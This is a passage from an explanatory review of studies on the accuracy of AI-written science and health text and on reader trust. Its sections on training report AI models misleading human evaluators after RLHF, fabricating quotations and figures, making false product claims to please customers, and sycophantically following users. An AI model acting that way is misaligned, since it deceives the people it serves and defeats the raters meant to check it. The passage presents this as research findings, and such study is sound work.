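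Another 2026 analysis of the same product, by the AI start-up Oumi for the *New York Times*, produced a more alarming figure. Oumi examined 4,326 searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Overviews answered correctly 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with its replacement, Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes" and, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, complained of errors in the benchmark that supplied the questions. Such errors would distort the accuracy figures, but they wouldn't explain why readers could verify a smaller share of the correct answers from the links.

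The 11% and 56% figures differ mostly because Xu and colleagues counted individual claims, while Oumi counted whole answers. The Overviews in Xu and colleagues' study contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of them had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of Overviews would contain at least one, so they must be concentrated in some Overviews.

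This explanation doesn't work for the third study. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and, like Xu and colleagues, counted individual statements. After correcting for a checking program that was too strict, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

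In one study, 43% of cited health statements lacked support, compared with 5% of health claims in the other. Google may have changed its system between April and September, but differences in method could account for much of the gap. Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that imitates real conversations, whereas trending searches are usually a few words long. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview backed it up, while Agnoli and colleagues appear to have required support from the pages attached to that statement. The stricter rule better reflects what readers find when they click the link beside a sentence.

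The 56.7% might even be too favourable. When some of the cited pages were unreadable, Agnoli and colleagues kept a statement if another page supported it and dropped it if none did, so they excluded possible failures while keeping every success they found. Their figure is the better guide for someone who types in a long description of a medical problem. Such a reader is also more likely to get no citations, since Overviews had none for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

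The studies compared the cited sites with different sets of search results, which may be why they also seem to disagree about the sites' quality. Xu and colleagues found the sites more credible on average than the full first page of results, half of which came from social media and similar platforms, but slightly less credible than the top three. Agnoli and colleagues compared them only with the top five results and found them worse on four of six criteria. In a July 2026 report covered by Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), the children's advocacy group Common Sense found that Google's AI search features treated forum posts as comparable to peer-reviewed research, and gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence.

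### Tools that search the research literature

Tools built to search scientific papers can avoid most invented references. The best evidence comes from OpenScholar, an open-source system that finds relevant passages in 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

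The researchers also ran OpenScholar with GPT-4o as its underlying model, which shows how much the search system adds. Experts preferred GPT-4o's answers to those written by other experts 32% of the time when it worked alone and 70% of the time when it worked inside OpenScholar. A version of OpenScholar built on a much smaller model reached 51%. These figures measure preference rather than accuracy, but adding the search system also improved the correctness of GPT-4o's answers by 12%.

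OpenScholar's developers tested their own system, and it can draw only on open-access papers. Open-access and other publicly available articles make up only 30% to 50% of published studies, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. An answer could therefore cite every source correctly and still miss the most important trial. The developers say that language models can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

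Singha Roy and colleagues tested research agents and found that they can overclaim even when their citations are real, so readers still have to check the output, which can take much longer than producing it. Illingworth allows about two minutes to open a source and check one figure. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (February 2026) tested models on the background questions that accompany reviews of medical evidence. The models gave plausible-sounding answers in seconds, but evaluating and fact-checking them took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. Only one of the models, Perplexity, supplied citations.

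### Answers to medical questions

*Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, 2026) found that half of chatbots' answers to medical questions were problematic, 30% "somewhat" and 20% "highly" so. The study tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five topics, for 250 answers in total, and two experts per topic rated them. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

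Those rates don't describe ordinary use, because Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They seldom expressed doubt on any topic. Only two of the 250 answers were refusals, both from Meta AI. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. All five companies have since released newer models.

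Patients' own questions seem to produce fewer dangerous answers. The rosacea paper summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues in which the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *EClinicalMedicine*, gives examples that appear to come from the same study. One chatbot recommended water for infants, which is unsafe, and another answer left out the emergency precautions for a miscarriage.

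Omissions like that one are the most consistent fault that the newer studies found. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* (September 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, on 20 questions each. None of the answers contained harmful advice or contradicted medical guidelines, but those from Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi left out more of the key information. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (June 2026) also found chatbot answers accurate overall but only moderately complete.

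Google's Overviews showed the same pattern, with lower scores. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade them against criteria written by physicians, and the Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. Some omissions are inevitable in texts that average 283 words. More seriously, where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made it. Overviews whose statements were better supported by the linked sources were no more accurate, so readers who find that the links match the text still can't assume that the advice is sound.

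On at least one set of questions, human experts gave a higher share of incorrect answers than chatbots did. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (February 2026) compared the two on questions about weight-loss surgery and rated 5.36% of the chatbots' answers incorrect, against 17.34% of the experts'. None of the incorrect answers came from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, though both were already old models. But the researchers counted an answer as incorrect if it left out key information, so some of the experts' incorrect answers may have been short but contained nothing false.

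## Why models write convincingly when they are wrong

Companies build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and avoids unwanted behaviour. Researchers have looked for the source of convincing errors in both stages, and in the prompts and documents that a finished model receives. Their explanations are compatible, so several may apply to the same wrong answer. The support for them ranges from proofs and experiments to little more than plausibility.

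### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Students guess on exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess for the same reason. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, then

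expected score of a guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of "I don't know" = 0

A guess beats an abstention whenever p is above zero. Even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The sums change if the test deducts k points for each error:

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × k

Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions, and setting the penalty for an error to k = t ÷ (1 − t). A guess then has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of three points, though the paper says two. The table shows the expected score of a guess under four scoring rules. Abstaining always scores 0, so a model should guess only where that score is positive.

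| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

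Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes something made up. This kind of scoring also favours precision. A model asked for a date can earn a point with "September 30" but not with "sometime in autumn", even if it has good evidence only for the season.

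The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and anyone can check how the benchmarks award points. The claim that this scoring makes models guess is an inference. Benchmarks affect a model only if developers train it with similar scoring or use the results to choose between versions, and Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules to compare them. Developers face much the same leaderboards, yet the guessing rates of leading models in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%, so a company can evidently resist the incentive. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and their explanation places much of the responsibility on benchmarks that the whole field shares.

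The incentive is a better explanation for why a model answers at all than for why the answer sounds sure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They hedged even fewer of their right answers (11.1%), so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But a reader who believed only the unhedged answers would still have been wrong 40% of the time.

### Facts that follow no pattern

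Scoring can't explain why a model lacks the answer in the first place, or why its guess looks so plausible. Kalai and colleagues trace both to pretraining. A model that writes only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell valid statements from plausible errors. They prove that, apart from some correction terms that are often small,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when telling valid statements from invalid ones

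Models can learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't. A model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can learn what a date looks like but not which date is right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

After pretraining, a model's error rate on facts of this kind should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so real models, which learn from text that contains errors, could do worse.

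Many scientific details are like birthdays in that a model can't work them out from other facts. For example, nothing else about a little-known trial would let a model infer that it enrolled 212 people and not 187. The argument from Kalai and colleagues therefore fits invented statistics and references well. It fits less well with mistakes about subjects that follow rules, such as GPT-4 Turbo's claim that air can't cast a shadow. For other kinds of error, Kalai and colleagues list other causes, including models that are badly suited to the task and falsehoods in the training text.

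The proof applies only to a model whose probabilities match the text it learned from, as they tend to after pretraining, so it doesn't make made-up answers inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. Post-training could in principle teach a chatbot to do the same, but it often teaches it to please the people who rate it.

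### Training on human approval

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

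In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by accident. They gave a small model, Llama-2-7B, questions about long passages, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had it choose an answer and argue for it. They trained one version using a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers. They also trained a small programming model, rewarding it for code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

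People then judged the models' work from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
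|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was unearned. After the task-specific training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

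The untrained model also invented evidence, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the trained model's was more convincing. In an argument about open-access journals, the trained model supplied quotations with precise economic figures, which the researchers identify as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the wrong answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

Later work casts doubt on much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was right.

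Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Their results don't support their claim that the missing text fully explains the original pattern. When they cut the passages again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompt must have made some of the difference.

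The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, so they can't say how many people their retrained model would have fooled. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that real raters don't have time to check a long article either.

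The critique is convincing about the size of the effect. A developer who wanted accurate answers about a document would give the model the document, so the jump from 41% to 65% is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. But the reply is right that people often rate answers without seeing the source. Someone who rates a chatbot's explanation of a physics paper from memory is in much the same position as the flawed reward model. The experiment is therefore best read as showing which answers win approval when raters can't check the facts.

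*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated shop. The title is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that shows no regard for the truth. A small Llama model advised customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. When the model had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature, it claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of cases before RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, and in 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

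The researchers also tested the model with multiple-choice questions about the facts. The results suggest that training weakened the link between the facts and the model's statements to the customer more than it impaired the model's ability to identify the facts. The experiment doesn't rely on cut-off passages, because the model received the product information, but it does depend on small, old models and a reward for pleasing a shopper on the spot. A company training a chatbot to explain science would presumably choose a better reward.

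Training on raters' approval, as in RLHF, favours whatever style the raters like, and raters don't always prefer answers that sound certain. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used set of ratings of answers about images, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4V and not from people. When two answers were of similar length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A model trained on those ratings might well learn to hedge more than the evidence requires. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders can only guess which style the raters preferred.

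### Exaggeration in the training text

Language models trained on news stories and press releases learn from many exaggerated accounts of research. Kalai and colleagues note that models are known to repeat factual errors from their training text. Models plausibly learn to exaggerate in the same way.

The evidence for that habit is indirect. The news-style rewrites that Belem and colleagues collected show that models can imitate a journalist's certainty when asked, but not that journalists' writing is the source of the same certainty in a plain summary.

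Human writing alone also can't explain why models differ so much. When rewriting the same findings as news, some models changed the certainty far more often than others, and they didn't all change it in the same direction. These models were presumably trained on many of the same papers and news sites. If that shared text were the whole cause, it should have had a similar effect on all of them. Companies select and weight their training text differently, which may explain part of the gap, but post-training is at least as likely a cause.

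*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave pretrained models and their post-trained versions the same openings to continue, and found that post-training moved the text away from ordinary human writing. The study concerns style rather than exaggeration, but a similar comparison could help show whether exaggeration comes from the pretraining text or from post-training. If a pretrained model overstated findings as often as its post-trained version did, the pretraining text would be the more likely cause. The test would need careful design, because models with only pretraining follow instructions poorly.

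Exaggeration could also build up from one generation of models to the next. Jang and colleagues, who found fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release, also found many more stock phrases. "Recent advancements in" and "extensive experiments across" each appeared 9.5 times as often in the later collection of abstracts, which was only 1.68 times as large. If language models wrote or polished many of these abstracts, models trained on them will learn from prose that earlier models have already made less cautious. This is still conjecture, because Jang and colleagues studied the abstracts and not any model trained on them.

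### Information that persuades and misinforms

A text can become more persuasive and less accurate at the same time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told every model to change the participant's mind but varied the method. In some conversations they told the model to use stories or moral appeals, in others to use facts and evidence, and in a basic version only to be as persuasive as it could.

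Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the participant's moral values persuaded less than the basic instruction, and tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point.

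The researchers then had a model with web search check 466,769 of the claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when models had to supply a lot of information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

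The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction produced an estimated 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 checkable claims, of which about one was inaccurate.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests instead that a model that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones and uses worse ones.

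A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among open models given identical chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The effects of further training depended on the method. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply at each turn raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on examples of persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion.

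How far this applies to science is uncertain. These conversations concerned political opinions, which cannot be marked right or wrong, and the models were instructed to persuade. A chatbot that explains a paper has no such instruction, and its reader usually has no position to defend. Experiments in which a model argues for right or wrong answers to quiz questions are a closer match.

Rand's mechanism is the most likely to apply to science, because it doesn't depend on politics. Someone who asks a chatbot for a detailed explanation with plenty of figures is also asking for many checkable claims. On a well-studied topic, the model may be able to supply enough true ones. On an obscure disease or a single small trial it may not, and the extra detail could make the answer less reliable even though it looks better researched. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make this a reasonable prediction,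 but they didn't test it.

### Following the documents it receives

A model can also write a convincing error because someone gave it bad material. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two customised versions of ChatGPT, both on GPT-5.1, without retraining the model. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of work outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative.

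One version answered questions about gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime first detected in 2015. The other covered the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant, but no accepted theory predicts it. Two experts marked each answer out of 10 for correctness. Answers from the customised versions scored between 0 and 2, while those from the unmodified ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10.

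The low-scoring answers were long, organised and fluent. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, the customised version answered yes and listed ten explanations, including the packing of spheres, knots in spacetime and the golden ratio. It described that view as consistent "across the literature", although this literature consisted only of the ten papers. The gravitational-wave version made a subtler error, correctly reporting that the LIGO observatory had detected real signals but denying that they were ripples in spacetime.

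The experiment shows that a model can write equally polished prose about good and bad physics, so readers can't use the polish to judge the physics. It doesn't show that ChatGPT drifts towards fringe science on its own, since the unmodified version gave mostly sound answers. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that anyone would currently come across a version like theirs. The marking was also not fully independent, because the physicists who chose the papers and questions apparently did the marking too.

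Even unmodified models can write as if a false premise were true. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up, for a physics journal, LIGO's supposed detection of a system containing a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none flagged that LIGO could not have detected such a system.

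Post-training may strengthen this tendency. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified components inside a model that carry a user's stated opinion into its answer. These components already existed after pretraining, but the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in the version trained to follow instructions. The components that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. We don't yet know whether the same components contributed to the fringe-physics answers, where the model was given an uploaded paper rather than a user's opinion.

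Collins and colleagues conclude that lay people could not tell the fringe answers from the sound ones. This is plausible, because they report that the non-physicists on their team couldn't have done so without help. But they inferred it without testing any lay readers, some of whom might have become suspicious when they saw that one constant had ten different explanations. A direct test would show both sets of answers to people without physics training and ask which they believed.

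## How readers rate AI-written science text and its author

Readers who can't check whether an explanation is correct can still rate it and its author, based on how easy the text is to follow, how neutral its tone is, how much detail it gives and who seems to have written it. Researchers usually collect these ratings on a five- or seven-point scale. A credibility rating measures how true the content seems, and a trustworthiness rating measures how expert, honest and well-meaning the source seems.

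Readers care a lot about how easy a text is to read. Community members who reviewed AI-written summaries for *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI* (2026) valued less jargon, a clear structure, concise wording and explanations of technical terms, all of which models are good at providing. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), an early comparison, participants found model-written text clearer and slightly more engaging than human-written text, and spent a little less time reading it. They didn't rate it as more competent or more trustworthy.

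### GPT-4 against the scientists' own summaries

The journal *PNAS* asks its authors for a "significance statement", a summary of up to 120 words for readers outside their field. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared 34,584 of these statements with the abstracts of the same papers and found them only slightly simpler (Cohen's d = 0.31, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium). Markowitz then gave 800 of the abstracts to GPT-4, along with the journal's instructions for authors.

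GPT-4's statements were simpler than the scientists' (d = 0.58). They used more everyday words and scored better for readability, though their style was just as formal. Both were still hard to read. On the Flesch scale, where 100 is very easy and anything below 30 suits advanced readers, GPT-4's statements averaged 18 and the scientists' 13.

In the next study, 274 people in the US each read three summaries and were randomly shown either GPT-4's version or the scientists', without being told which. They rated the scientist who had supposedly written each summary, and how much they agreed that a human or an AI had written it. A third study repeated this with 250 new people, who read five summaries each. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

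| Rating | Study 2, GPT-4 | Study 2, scientists | Study 3, GPT-4 | Study 3, scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |
| Written by a human | 4.80 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 4.27 |
| Written by AI | 3.68 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 4.08 |

In Study 2, readers of GPT-4's text thought the scientist was more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. They were also more likely to think a human had written the text. Study 3 replicated the results for intelligence and authorship, but its differences in credibility and trustworthiness were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

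Markowitz's choice of texts may explain this. Study 2 used the five pairs of summaries that differed most in everyday vocabulary, while Study 3 used the top 20, so its average contrast was weaker. A typical pair would differ even less and might produce no gain in trust. The experiments suggest that simple wording makes scientists seem more trustworthy. They included no simple summaries by human writers, so they don't show that GPT-4 summaries have any advantage beyond simple wording.

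Study 3 also tested comprehension by asking readers a multiple-choice question about each summary and then having them describe the research in their own words. Readers did no better on the multiple-choice questions after reading GPT-4's version (p = 0.11), but they got higher marks for their descriptions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o marked the descriptions without being told which version each person had read. Human markers would have made this result more convincing, since GPT-4 had also written the summaries being tested.

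Nobody checked whether GPT-4's summaries were accurate, and Markowitz leaves expert ratings to future research. If GPT-4 dropped a hedge or broadened a claim, a reader could understand the summary perfectly and still get the wrong idea of the paper.

### Health texts judged blind

Readers favoured the model more clearly in a comparison of articles correcting false claims about COVID-19. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and two open models wrote about claims that professional fact-checkers had covered in 2020. Ninety-nine US adults each compared five pairs of articles without knowing that AI was involved. They preferred the model's article for clarity, for completeness and for persuasiveness in about 62% of the 495 comparisons each. They preferred the human article for completeness and for persuasiveness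 in roughly 30% each.

The preference is surprising because the models' articles did worse on several automatic measures. Across the whole collection, they cited less evidence, expressed less certainty and were harder to read according to standard formulas. The readers still praised their focus, neutral tone, professional look and accessible language. Evidently, a neutral text can persuade people without sounding more certain than its rival.

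To match article lengths, Zhou and colleagues used only human articles of 250 to 350 words, although the average was 765. Readers therefore didn't see the longer articles, where fact-checkers had more room to lay out their evidence. The models also sometimes reached the wrong verdict; with examples in the prompt, they recognised about 94% of the false claims. The preference figures don't separate articles with the right verdict from those with the wrong one, so they can't show whether readers would have noticed the errors.

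Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) ran a similar test in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*. ChatGPT-4o wrote plain-language summaries from the abstracts of 18 Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments. Thirteen assessors rated these and the published human versions without knowing who had written them. The median readability score was 10 out of 10 for ChatGPT's summaries and 8 for the human ones. Assessors would have submitted ChatGPT's summary in 64% of cases and the human one in 36%. They identified ChatGPT's work 20% of the time and mistook it for a human's 57% of the time.

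The assessments in this trial were blinded but not fully independent. Two of the assessors were co-authors of the paper, and each rated all 36 summaries, so together they supplied half of the 144 planned assessments. They also filled in a checklist based on Cochrane's guidance, on which ChatGPT scored higher than the human authors. ChatGPT described the limitations of the evidence well enough in 64% of cases, compared with 36% for the human authors. But the checklist did not cover whether the summary was faithful to the review.

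### Guessing who wrote an abstract

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists can spot a model's work. Its 69 participants were trained in machine learning, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one. The researchers took abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produce two alternatives to each, one by editing the scientists' abstract and the other by writing a new one from the rest of the paper. Each participant rated abstracts of three papers. About half knew how each abstract had been written, and the others had to guess.

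Participants correctly identified an abstract's authorship in 35 of 98 guesses (36%), compared with 33% expected by chance, though they were moderately confident in their answers. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written by itself, they identified three and thought 20 were written entirely by humans. A participant attributed one of these abstracts to "a well educated researcher". Another attributed the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human-written abstract to a model.

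Participants gave clearly positive marks for clarity, completeness, interest and length to abstracts they believed were human-written, but not to those they believed a model had edited. Akpinar and colleagues interpret this as a preference for human authors. The evidence is thin, because participants guessed "written by a model" only ten times, and they rated those abstracts slightly clearer than the ones they believed were human-written. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have guessed that an abstract was human-written because they thought it was good. Trust did not vary significantly with participants' guesses.

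Participants then saw all three versions of each abstract side by side and picked a favourite. They chose the edited version 45% of the time and each of the others about 27% or 28%. Almost all of this preference came from the people who knew the source, who chose the edited version 55% of the time. Those who had to guess the source had no significant favourite. If editing had produced better abstracts, they should have preferred the edited version too. It seems more likely that the informed readers liked the idea of a human abstract polished by a model.

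Knowing the source also seemed to raise trust, the opposite of what most research on AI labels would predict. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human abstracts was 0.38 among guessers and 0.78 among informed readers. For edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. For abstracts written entirely by the model, they were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.54. Akpinar and colleagues write that disclosure helped these abstracts too. Only the higher average was significantly above zero, but that doesn't mean that disclosure changed anything.

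### A scientist, a chatbot and a disclaimer

Naming the source had a clearer effect when the alternative to AI was a scientist. In *AI talking science* (*JCOM*, 2026), Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 German adults the same correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They told some participants that it came from "ChatAI", an invented chatbot, and others that it came from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt".

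Readers rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also found the information more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). They thought the scientist more objective, and those who saw a source as objective also tended to trust it. The researchers had predicted higher ratings of trustworthiness and credibility for the chatbot, on the theory that people see machines as free of personal bias.

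This experiment named either a professor or a chatbot as the source and had no version without a named source, so the gap could reflect extra trust in the professor as much as distrust of the chatbot. Readers rated the chatbot well above the middle of the scale, so they did not reject it.

In an earlier experiment with 508 people, Greussing and colleagues tested a disclaimer. Everyone read the sunscreen information as a conversation with ChatAI, but half also saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might have quality problems. The warning had no significant effect on trust or credibility. Perceived objectivity fell slightly, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing opinions of chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the warning did.

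The result didn't change when the analysis excluded the 55% of participants who failed a check on whether they had taken in the warning, so overlooking it doesn't seem to be the full explanation. The researchers suggest that the warning was too general, much like the line under ChatGPT's answers that it "can make mistakes". It didn't identify which statement to doubt. The data are from October 2023, when chatbots were newer to most people.

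### The same text with and without a label

A purer test changes only whether a text carries an AI label. In the largest such experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), a random sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small icon.

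The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of its range. It also made people less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of how generative AI produces text. This suggests some of the reaction to a label is surprise, which should fade as people get used to AI-written text.

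König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, used nutrition advice, which is closer to science communication than the policy topic above. ChatGPT wrote three short texts, and a nutritional scientist checked that they were correct. In an analysis of 774 German adults, a note naming ChatGPT as the author made no significant difference to trust, interest, perceived understanding, or willingness to follow or share the advice.

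Only 41.5% of the people who saw the note could say afterwards that the text came from an AI. Better-educated readers and those who knew more about nutrition were more likely to notice it. Any effect limited to those who noticed would be less than half as large when averaged over everyone who saw the note. The difference in trust was significant in the full sample of 828, but it was no longer significant when König and colleagues removed 54 people who had said that their answers shouldn't be used.

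The timing of disclosure may matter as well as the wording. In a 2025 experiment with 1,500 people, Long, Oyewole and colleagues found that readers considered public health messages less credible when told at the start that AI had written them. Readers who found out only afterwards saw the institution behind the message as less trustworthy and less open. Those who were never told didn't suspect AI. A health agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI therefore avoids some loss of credibility but risks a greater loss of trust if readers find out later.

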